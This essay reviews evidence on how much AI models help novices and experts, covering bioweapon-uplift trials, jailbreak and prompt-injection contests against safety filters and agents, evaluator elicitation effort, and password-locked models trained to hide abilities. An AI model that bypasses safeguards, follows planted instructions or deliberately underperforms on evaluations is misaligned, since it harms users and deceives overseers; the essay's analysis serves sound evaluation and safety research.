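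But some of those 17 failures may have been due to bad advice from a model rather than clumsiness. A model could have given someone a wrong temperature or a wrong explanation of why the last attempt had failed, and the recount would miss this because it covers only the choices at the start. The procedural task is also evidence against a very high practical barrier. Specialists had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the field relies too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard, because some kinds of misuse would need only basic skills. Their experience gives the argument some weight, but experienced people tend to forget how hard the basics were.

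Wrong answers from the models explain at least some of the failures in the design task. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may not discover the error until days later, when the experiment fails for no obvious reason.

The best evidence for poor elicitation comes from the other trial, by Zhang and colleagues. Its tasks were entirely digital, so nobody could fail them for lack of practical skill. On two of the tests, models alone did far better than novices with access to models, so the novices must have chosen the wrong model, asked badly or overruled good answers. This doesn't show that novices in the laboratory trial also got much less from the models than they could have, since those models were sometimes wrong about the very thing people needed.

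Poor prompting and wrong answers are also hard to separate in principle, because either a better prompt or a better model can fix the same failure. The invented figures below show how often a model gives correct advice on a design problem.

| Who writes the prompt | Mid-2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40 | 80 |
| Elicitation expert | 80 | 85 |

As with the gains from better image generators, the credit each change gets depends on the order in which we count them. The change counted first gets 40 points, and the other gets 5. If the real figures are similar, there is no single answer to whether the prompts or the models were to blame in 2025.

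Researchers could still find out which figures are right by having three groups put the problems from the design task to the same mid-2025 models: novices, elicitation experts who know no biology, and biologists who are also skilled with models. If the elicitation experts get correct advice where the novices didn't, the novices lacked skill in using the models. If only the biologists get it, the novices lacked knowledge of biology. If nobody does, the models weren't good enough, and training in prompting wouldn't have helped.

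To measure how much a lack of practical skill holds novices back, researchers would need another group of novices who receive correct written instructions and no model. Bad advice could not explain the failures in that group. Suppose 45% of them succeed, compared with 15% of novices who have a model. Lack of practical skill would then account for most of the failures, but better advice could still triple the number of successes. If only 17% succeed with correct instructions, better models and better prompts would add almost nothing unless they could also teach manual skills.

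Trials like this are rare. One of the people who helped set up the laboratory trial thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of talented people, especially people who can run operations, rather than a shortage of money (METR, 2026). The same person proposes holding such trials periodically, even if a model is already in use when the results arrive, since a developer can still tighten the safeguards on a model it controls. That wouldn't work for a model that people have been allowed to download, because nobody can take it back if a trial shows that novices can do more with it than expected.

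## Trials that compare novices with experts

Trials that test only novices can't show whether someone who knows the subject would get more out of the same model. A few trials have included people with different levels of expertise. Most of them concern biological weapons or hacking, so the researchers published scores but few details of the tasks. None gives a clear answer, mainly because the people called experts differed from the other participants in several ways.

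### A hundred people and two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the best-known example, tested 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five questions about stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

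GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

The experts and students used different models, which makes it hard to conclude that experts gain more than novices. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, refusals or technical errors came up in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. By another, the gap was smaller, with 28 affected responses among the students and 17 among the experts.

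The students had more practice with models than the experts. About half of the students used one every day outside the study, compared with very few of the experts. OpenAI taught the participants some prompting techniques beforehand and found no link between earlier experience and accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out.

So the experts knew more biology than the students, had less practice with models, and used a model that refused less. We would expect their knowledge and the less restrictive model to increase their gain, and their lack of practice to reduce it, but we can't tell from the trial by how much. OpenAI also avoided drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because the students, whose median age was 25, turned out to be more educated and experienced than it had intended.

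Chance could also explain the 0.63-point difference between the two gains. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 25 people in each group, the margin of error would be about ±1.1 points on each gain and ±1.6 points on the difference between them.

### The team that knew models but not biology

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, tested teams instead of individuals. In the summer of 2023, 15 teams of three played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios.

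Twelve of the teams were mixed. The researchers suggested that each include a strategist, at least one person with biology experience, and one with language model experience. Four of these teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots, called A and B in the study.

Judges scored the biological and the operational side of each plan from 1 to 9. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a team couldn't make up for a very low score on one side with a good score on the other. One team scored 1.25 and 4.5, for a combined score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

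No plan was good enough to carry out. The mixed teams averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four mixed teams without a chatbot ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

The mixed teams combined knowledge of biology with experience of models, so we can't separate the effects of the two from their scores. Three additional teams, all working on the third scenario, allow a somewhat clearer comparison. Two knew about operations but had little experience of either biology or models. The other was highly experienced with models, including getting past refusals, but had no background in biology or operations.

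| Team in the third scenario | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| New to biology and to models | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Skilled with models, new to biology | – | – | 5.24 |

The team skilled with models scored highest of the 15 teams. There are two problems with treating this as strong evidence that skill at elicitation can make up for a lack of biology knowledge.

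The team started late, and its plan went to four judges instead of eight. It also skipped the formal discussion. The other teams' scores fell by more than half a point on average after that discussion. A half-point drop would have left this team at 4.74, still the best score in its scenario but lower than the 5.11 that a mixed team scored in an easier one.

Second, the team doesn't seem to have succeeded because of the chatbot. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that skill at getting past refusals had made no difference. They attributed the high biology score to careful reading of the academic literature. The team's members may have been good researchers, which would have helped them just as much without a model.

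The study could not test this because none of the three additional teams had a counterpart with only the internet. The teams that were new to both subjects scored very low, but they might have scored even lower without a chatbot, or higher if they hadn't wasted time on it. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither this study nor OpenAI's should be treated as conclusive.

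Meta avoided one of these problems by giving novices and experts the same model. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models describes a hacking trial with 62 Meta staff, half novices and half experts in offensive security. They attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with Llama 3 405B as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice or tiredness could have affected the second result. Meta grouped people by hacking experience, so the trial can't show what difference skill with models made.

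### PhD biologists and newer models

Developers now report most of their expert trials in system cards, the documents that cover a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol involving a known virus. None specialised in biological weapons or in defence against them. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. In five more runs, Mythos Preview worked without a human user but with extra tools.

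Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, and those written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with each model contained two critical failures, so the newer model, Mythos Preview, improved the average result but not the best one.

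Only 28 people took part in this trial, but some summaries give 33 participants, a total that includes the five runs without a user. Those summaries also give scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. The scores are less certain, since *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group. This may be because Anthropic's chart also includes the control group from an earlier trial.

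The runs without a user averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with the same model, so a PhD in biology may not be enough to add much to a strong model's work. But there were only five runs, and the extra tools may have helped. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices also often did worse than models working alone.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with similar training to develop a catastrophic scenario using Mythos Preview. Graders judged none of the plans to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology and biological defence could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Both groups could be called "experts", even though the specialists did much better.

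Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a later exercise that compared biologists with different specialisms. Five PhD-level biologists, two specialising in plant diseases and three general microbiologists, each worked with an elicitation expert on how to protect a crop against an engineered disease.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' main advantage was noticing technical details, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.

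Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise think the generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge. That is plausible, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, every team used the model, so we don't know how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it. Every team also had an elicitation expert, so we can't tell whether the generalists would have done as well without that help.

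### Eight groups instead of two

To separate knowledge of the subject from skill with models, researchers would need four kinds of participant, covering every combination of the two. They would have to split each kind at random into a group with the model and a group without it, making eight groups, and give everyone with the model the same version.

Suppose the trial produced the following uplifts, in points:

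| | Novice with models | Elicitation expert |
|---|---|---|
| Novice in biology | 5 | 20 |
| Domain expert in biology | 15 | 50 |

Elicitation skill would then be worth 15 extra points of uplift to a novice in biology and 35 to a biologist. The two abilities would reinforce each other, perhaps because biologists can make better use of the extra answers they get from good prompting. If elicitation skill were worth less to biologists than to novices, the abilities would partly substitute for each other. A trial that only compared people who lack both abilities with people who have both would find uplifts of 5 and 50, and we couldn't tell from those results where the 45-point difference came from.

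At least one group of participants roughly fits each of the four combinations, but the groups come from different trials.

| | Little skill with models | Much skill with models |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of biology | Two of RAND's teams; no comparison without a model | One of RAND's teams; no comparison without a model |
| Much knowledge of biology | Most of OpenAI's experts; compared with experts who had only the internet | Anthropic's biologists paired with elicitation experts; no comparison without a model |

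Only OpenAI's experts had a proper control group, and they used a version of GPT-4 that wasn't available to the public. OpenAI's students are hard to place in the table because they knew some biology and differed widely in how often they used models. The participants in the novice trials of 2026 also varied in their experience with models.

Running all eight groups in one trial would be expensive. It would also leave a problem like the one in the RAND study, since people who are already skilled with models may be better at research in general. Researchers can't randomly assign people to be elicitation experts, but they can randomly assign partners. Half of the biologists and half of the biology novices could work with an elicitation expert, and the rest with an equally well-educated partner who has no special skill with models. Repeating the trial without the model would show how much the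 partners helped in other ways. The exercise with Mythos 5.1 gave every participant an elicitation expert as a partner, so its results can't show how much difference having one made.

### The case for novices and the case for experts

Some people expect novices to gain most because they have most to learn. A novice may be unable to start without a model to explain basic terms that a biologist already knows. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it was most helpful in the areas a user knew least about. In OpenAI's trial, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who worked without it on two of the five tasks.

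One of the Mythos Preview specialists pointed out that this impression could be misleading, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. A virologist may think the model is much better at engineering than at virology only because they can't spot its engineering errors. Scores from independent graders would avoid this problem, but the specialists were reporting their own impressions.

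Other people expect experts to gain more because they can ask better questions and reject bad answers. OpenAI read a small sample of conversations and found that the experts asked more detailed questions. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, which a novice would have little reason to question.

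The experts' advantage should be greatest on long tasks where one mistake can ruin the whole result. On short questions it may be small or even negative, because experts can be too confident in their own views. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did.

Experts also disagree with one another. Three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. They may have asked for different things or had different standards, but people with the same qualifications might also differ in how well they use a model.

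GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents that operate specialised biology software could help both novices and experts, in different ways. Agents make the software accessible to novices, which raises the "floor", and let experts test far more designs, which raises the "ceiling". If so, asking which group gains more means comparing two different kinds of benefit.

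### How the choice of measure decides the answer

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether novices or experts gained more from a model. Suppose 100 apprentices and 100 experienced electricians each diagnose 100 wiring faults from written descriptions, with and without the model. A person has to get 80 right to qualify for a certificate and 25 right to be allowed to assist on a job.

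| | Apprentices | Electricians | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without the model | 10 | 60 | |
| Average score with the model | 30 | 85 | |
| Gain in points | 20 | 25 | Electricians |
| Score with the model divided by score without | 3.0 | 1.4 | Apprentices |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 3.8 | About equal |
| People who score at least 80 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 70 | Electricians |
| People who score at least 25 | 5 → 65 | 100 → 100 | Apprentices |

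Each of these answers is correct for some purpose. An employer who pays for each fault diagnosed would care about the gain in points. The ratio favours whoever starts lowest and can make a trivial change look dramatic, since going from 1 right answer to 4 is a fourfold improvement. Thresholds are most useful when partial success is worth nothing, but the result depends on where the threshold is set.

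In OpenAI's trial, the experts probably gained more than the students in proportion as well as in points. The experts' average score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 and the students' was 0.25 points higher, so the students would have gained more in proportion only if the experts' average without GPT-4 was more than 3.5 times theirs. That is unlikely, since GPT-4 was enough to bring the students up to the experts' level on two tasks. The number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10 also rose on almost every task, but again not by a statistically significant amount.

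The choice of measure matters much more in the trial with Mythos Preview. The biologists using it had about a third fewer critical failures than those using Opus 4.6, but neither group produced a complete protocol.

A simplified calculation shows why a threshold of this kind tends to favour experts. Suppose that each of 18 steps is equally likely to go wrong and that mistakes are independent. If a model reduces a person's average from 6.6 mistakes to 4.3, their chance of making none rises from 0.03% to 0.7%. If it reduces a specialist's average from one mistake to half a mistake, the specialist's chance of making none rises from 36% to 60%. The specialist gains 24 percentage points and the other person gains less than one, even though the model removed far fewer mistakes for the specialist.

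Mistakes tend to cluster, since someone who misunderstands one step is likely to get related steps wrong too. The true chances would therefore be different, but the pattern probably holds for any long task that allows no serious errors. People who are already close to succeeding gain the most from a small improvement, while novices may learn a lot and still fail. The total number of extra successes also depends on how many people of each kind try, and there are far more novices than specialists.

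## Who succeeds in red teaming

Trials with novices and experts are expensive, and few have included more than a couple of hundred people. Red teaming, in which developers and governments authorise people to try to make a model do what it should not, has attracted thousands of participants. Organisers usually present the results as findings about the model, but the results also show how much people differ in their ability to get past safeguards.

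### The crowdworkers of 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make its models say offensive or harmful things. Each worker chatted with a randomly assigned model, usually for up to four turns, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attempts in total.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The people who made the most attempts weren't necessarily skilled, because most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused one template with different words filled in.

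To compare the workers' skill, the researchers had a program score how harmful the models' replies were. They estimated how effective each worker was, adjusting for which models that person had attacked. Some workers were particularly effective.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Workers reported succeeding about 35% of the time. For 1,000 of the attempts, three other people read the conversation and rated it too. Agreement among the four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 without the original worker's rating. Judging some attempts also required subject knowledge. If a worker obtained instructions for a bomb, the researchers could not know whether that worker was able to judge their quality.

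### What share of people succeed

Later programmes had clearer rules. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Most of the contest's eleven tasks involved getting protected information out of a chatbot.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that block questions about weapons. In the first, invited participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The second was a week-long public demo in February 2025 with eight levels, each with one question.

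| Programme and result | Who is counted | People | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest: at least one task | Everyone who registered | 504 | 217 | 43% |
| Contest: all eleven tasks | Everyone who registered | 504 | 72 | 14% |
| Contest: all eleven tasks | Those who solved at least one | 217 | 72 | 33% |
| Anthropic's invited test: universal jailbreak | Active participants | 183 | 0 | 0% |
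| Anthropic's demo: at least one level | Everyone who tried it | 13,960 | 339 | 2.4% |
| Anthropic's demo: all eight levels | Everyone who tried it | 13,960 | 4 | 0.03% |
| Anthropic's demo: all eight levels | Those who passed at least one | 339 | 4 | 1.2% |

The share of people who succeeded on all eight levels of the demo is about 40 times higher if we count only the 339 who passed the first. Anthropic used this smaller group to see how well the filters worked against people with jailbreaking experience. But passing a level is itself a success, so counting only this group leaves out most of the people who failed. Those people spent roughly half an hour each on the demo, compared with about 11 hours for the 339, so we can't tell how many would have succeeded if they had kept going.

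Prizes also affect who takes part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in the invited test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the test, reports that most of the 405 people invited had experience of jailbreaking and that some hunted for security flaws full-time. Such results are more useful for predicting what motivated attackers will do than what a typical user could do.

### Skill or persistence

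*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. Several AI companies and government institutes supported the competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful for about 88% of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if these were the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. They would have averaged about 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the others, because they each made about 60 times as many attempts.

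The most successful attackers may still have been more skilled than the others. They may have spent more time on the hardest models, which would have lowered their success rate. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who are good at something are also more likely to persist with it. The researchers also found five groups of attacks that worked on several tasks with only small changes, and four of those groups each came from a single person.

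The HackerOne contest provides better evidence of lasting differences in skill. Of the 124 participants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last and hardest one. Of the 46 others who started it, only one did. (The last task counts towards the ten, but 72 of the 73 had solved all eleven, so this makes almost no difference.)

When a few people produce most of the successes, the average is a poor guide to the typical participant. In the competition analysed by Dziemian and colleagues, the average was 19 successes per person, but it would have been 2.5 without the top 50. The overall average could also have been very different if a handful of those 50 had not taken part. The comparison between models was more reliable, since the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

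Even a large total doesn't show how successes were spread across participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people. That averages about 31 successes per person, but the total would be the same if 50 people had produced nearly all of them.

Success rates from different programmes are also hard to compare. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and had between thirty minutes and two weeks. The researchers then gave an automated attacker 45 versions of the instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. It succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. People might react differently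 from an automated attacker, and all 45 versions came from five templates, so other differences between the templates could explain some of the effect.

### What expert hours measure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it is more useful to measure how long a system takes to break than whether it can be broken. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

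The two times measure different kinds of work. In the ten-minute case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the result mostly shows that a known method still worked. The seven hours were how long one skilled person took to develop a new method.

The comparison also gives only one time for each system, so it doesn't show how much experts differ. In the HackerOne contest, the median time from starting a first task to solving one was 19 minutes, but the middle half of participants took from about 10 minutes to more than 70. Another expert might have broken the second system in two hours or in thirty. The 40-fold difference is probably too large to be due only to who did the testing, but the exact figure is only a rough estimate.

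The comparison also doesn't show that new models in general are 40 times harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute says that progress has been uneven and that some recent systems can still be broken with basic methods. The difficulty also depends on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

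Expert hours don't include the years of practice behind them, but they still help with security planning because they can be compared with the expert time an attacker could get. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a group that already has an expert, but it might be a serious obstacle for someone acting alone who would first have to become one.

### When nobody succeeds

A developer may report that a team of experts tried to break its model and failed. By the rule of three, if nobody succeeds in n independent tries, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success on each try is below about 3/n.

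The rule comes from asking how high the chance of success, p, could be before total failure became surprising. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If ten experts each try to break a model and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% on the share of similar experts who could break it. The exact bound is 26%, because the approximation is a little too high for small groups, so a quarter of similar experts could still be able to do it. If the true share were only 5%, all ten would fail 60% of the time. But if 100 equally skilled people attacked the model after its release, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%.

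None of the 183 people in Anthropic's invited test succeeded, which gives a much tighter upper bound of 1.6%. Up to 16 in 1,000 similar people might still succeed.

The n in the rule must count independent tries, and that number is usually closer to the number of people than to the number of messages or hours. Participants in Anthropic's invited test spent more than 3,000 hours on it, but those hours don't count as 3,000 tries, because people who are stuck tend to try variations on the same idea. Ten colleagues who share notes and follow one plan may be closer to one try than to ten.

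The bound also applies only to people with the same skills, time and incentives. In Anthropic's public demo, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the demo had ended after five days with the same 339 people, the rule would have given an upper bound of 0.9%. Two days later, 1.2% had succeeded. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to keep trying.

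### When an expert can stand in for a novice

An expert's quick success with a published method is a fairly good guide to what novices can do, because novices can copy the method. They may not need a special method at all, since most novices in the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. An expert's success after hours of original work is a much worse guide, and the UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its expert's seven hours to develop a similar attack.

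An expert's failure suggests that a novice working alone would probably fail too. It is weaker evidence about thousands of novices, who together may try things that no expert on a small team thought of. Even experts often miss what other experts find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested this on a computer network instead of a model. Together, the professionals found 49 weaknesses, but each person found only 3 to 13. Two weaknesses were each found by most of them, but most of the others were found by only one or two people. The time they spent actively working was unrelated to their success.

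Different kinds of people also look for different problems. Ganguli and colleagues note that none of the crowdworkers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models' training data included some code. They also note that Anthropic staff found kinds of attack the workers had missed. Knowledge of the subject can help too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups had 45 minutes each to make a model behave harmfully, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Without a comparison group, we can't say how much their personal experience helped, but a team of only security experts might not have recognised the same harms.

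### Refusal is not the same as ability

Most red teaming tests whether people can get a model to comply, not whether its answers are good. The attempts that Ganguli and colleagues collected include 916 that sought personal information such as addresses. Some of the details the models gave appeared to be invented, so a worker could have rated an attempt as a success even though the model had revealed nothing about a real person.

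Anthropic's demo had a stricter test. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and looked for shared details. It didn't check whether the answers were true either, so an answer could still pass if both models made the same mistake. The grader also gave participants immediate feedback. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked, which is much harder and slower, especially for a novice in the subject.

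The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns that its results don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Whether an expert needs ten minutes or seven hours to break a model's safeguards also doesn't show how capable the model is in biology. Testers can measure that with a version without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial. Red teaming can then help show who could reach those abilities in the public version.

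## What developers and evaluators can get out with more effort

Organisations that test models professionally can put far more effort into a test than most users would. They can build a better harness, pay for longer runs and more attempts, or train the model further on the task. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind and estimated how much more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same gains. For most methods, they estimated more than a fivefold increase. Models have changed a great deal since then, and in more recent tests extra effort sometimes raised a score enormously and sometimes made no difference.

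### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example of a very large gain. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before it acts. The table shows the percentage scores and the cost of each set of runs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Harness with OpenAI's features | Cost |
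|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 percentage points in the standard harness. Changing the harness added 61.5 points even with no reasoning effort, so a tester who only turned up the reasoning would have missed most of the possible gain. Spending more money did not guarantee a better result either, since the most expensive set of runs had one of the lowest scores.

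The standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but others sometimes mix them up. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from the second harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

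A specialised harness doesn't always help. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Because AI companies have put so much work into their own coding products, some people suspected that METR's harnesses held the models back. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that neither company's product outperformed METR's default harnesses.

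METR's harnesses had probably already given the models most of what they needed, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately minimal. But METR's measurements are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a commenter apparently from METR agreed that the margins of error were large and that there were too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most estimates stayed within their earlier margins after METR changed its testing software, but METR added new tasks at the same time, so the effects of the two changes could have partly cancelled out.

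### More money and more attempts

Extra effort can also mean letting a model work longer or try again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and several versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5.

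| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra had already solved problems 74 and 126 in the original test. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so repeating the original test might not have solved any of them. But Epoch AI changed the budget and the harness together, and didn't do so systematically, so we can't tell how much each helped.

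The original test cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $200,000. Most of the money went on attempts that failed. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total, so a report of only the successes would make the work look far less expensive than it was.

Even this much effort doesn't show the limit of what Astra can do. Most of the unsolved problems received only two to five attempts. Three independent failures are consistent with a chance of success as high as 63% on each attempt, by the same calculation as for red teams that all fail. Writing a proof in Lean can also be much harder than finding it. An AI-generated proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

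Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by any person or model, so 17 out of 68 isn't a score for Astra. Still, OpenAI's proofs showed within two months that the original 3% wasn't the limit of what AI could do with these problems.

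The fixed budget, by contrast, lets evaluators compare models systematically. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that individual breakthroughs don't amount to a systematic study, because a study has to give every model the same problems and the same budget. AI companies also seldom disclose how many failed attempts came before a breakthrough. The two kinds of test can inform each other. Epoch AI says in *About FrontierMath* (2026), which covers a separate set of open problems, that it hopes to copy techniques from recent discoveries to see whether they improve its own results.

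### Hiding an ability on purpose

In all these tests, nobody knows how well the model could have done with the best possible effort from testers. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability in a model and then checking whether testers can recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words like a professional, but may not paste in a French dictionary.

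Few natural examples of hidden abilities have come to light. In one, which Perez and colleagues reported in 2022, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created their own examples, called password-locked models. The method works as follows:

1. Train a strong model to do a task well, and collect its answers.
2. Collect a much weaker model's answers to the same kind of question.
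3. Put a password in some of the prompts and train the original strong model to give strong answers to those prompts.
4. In the same training, teach it to imitate the weak model whenever the password is missing.
5. Ask testers to recover the strong performance without telling them the password.

In the programming task, for instance, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like a model with 1 billion. The password shows how well the locked model can really do, so researchers can work out what share of the hidden performance a tester has recovered:

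recovered share = (score after the tester's work − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

Suppose a locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it. If a tester raises the score to 42% without the password, the tester has recovered 32 of the 40 missing percentage points, or 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning (further training). For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training the model repeatedly on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

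Fine-tuning also restored abilities that the training examples didn't cover. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and fine-tuning could recover abilities locked behind a different password. The model apparently learned to stop giving poor answers in general. But examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

### What the tester has to have

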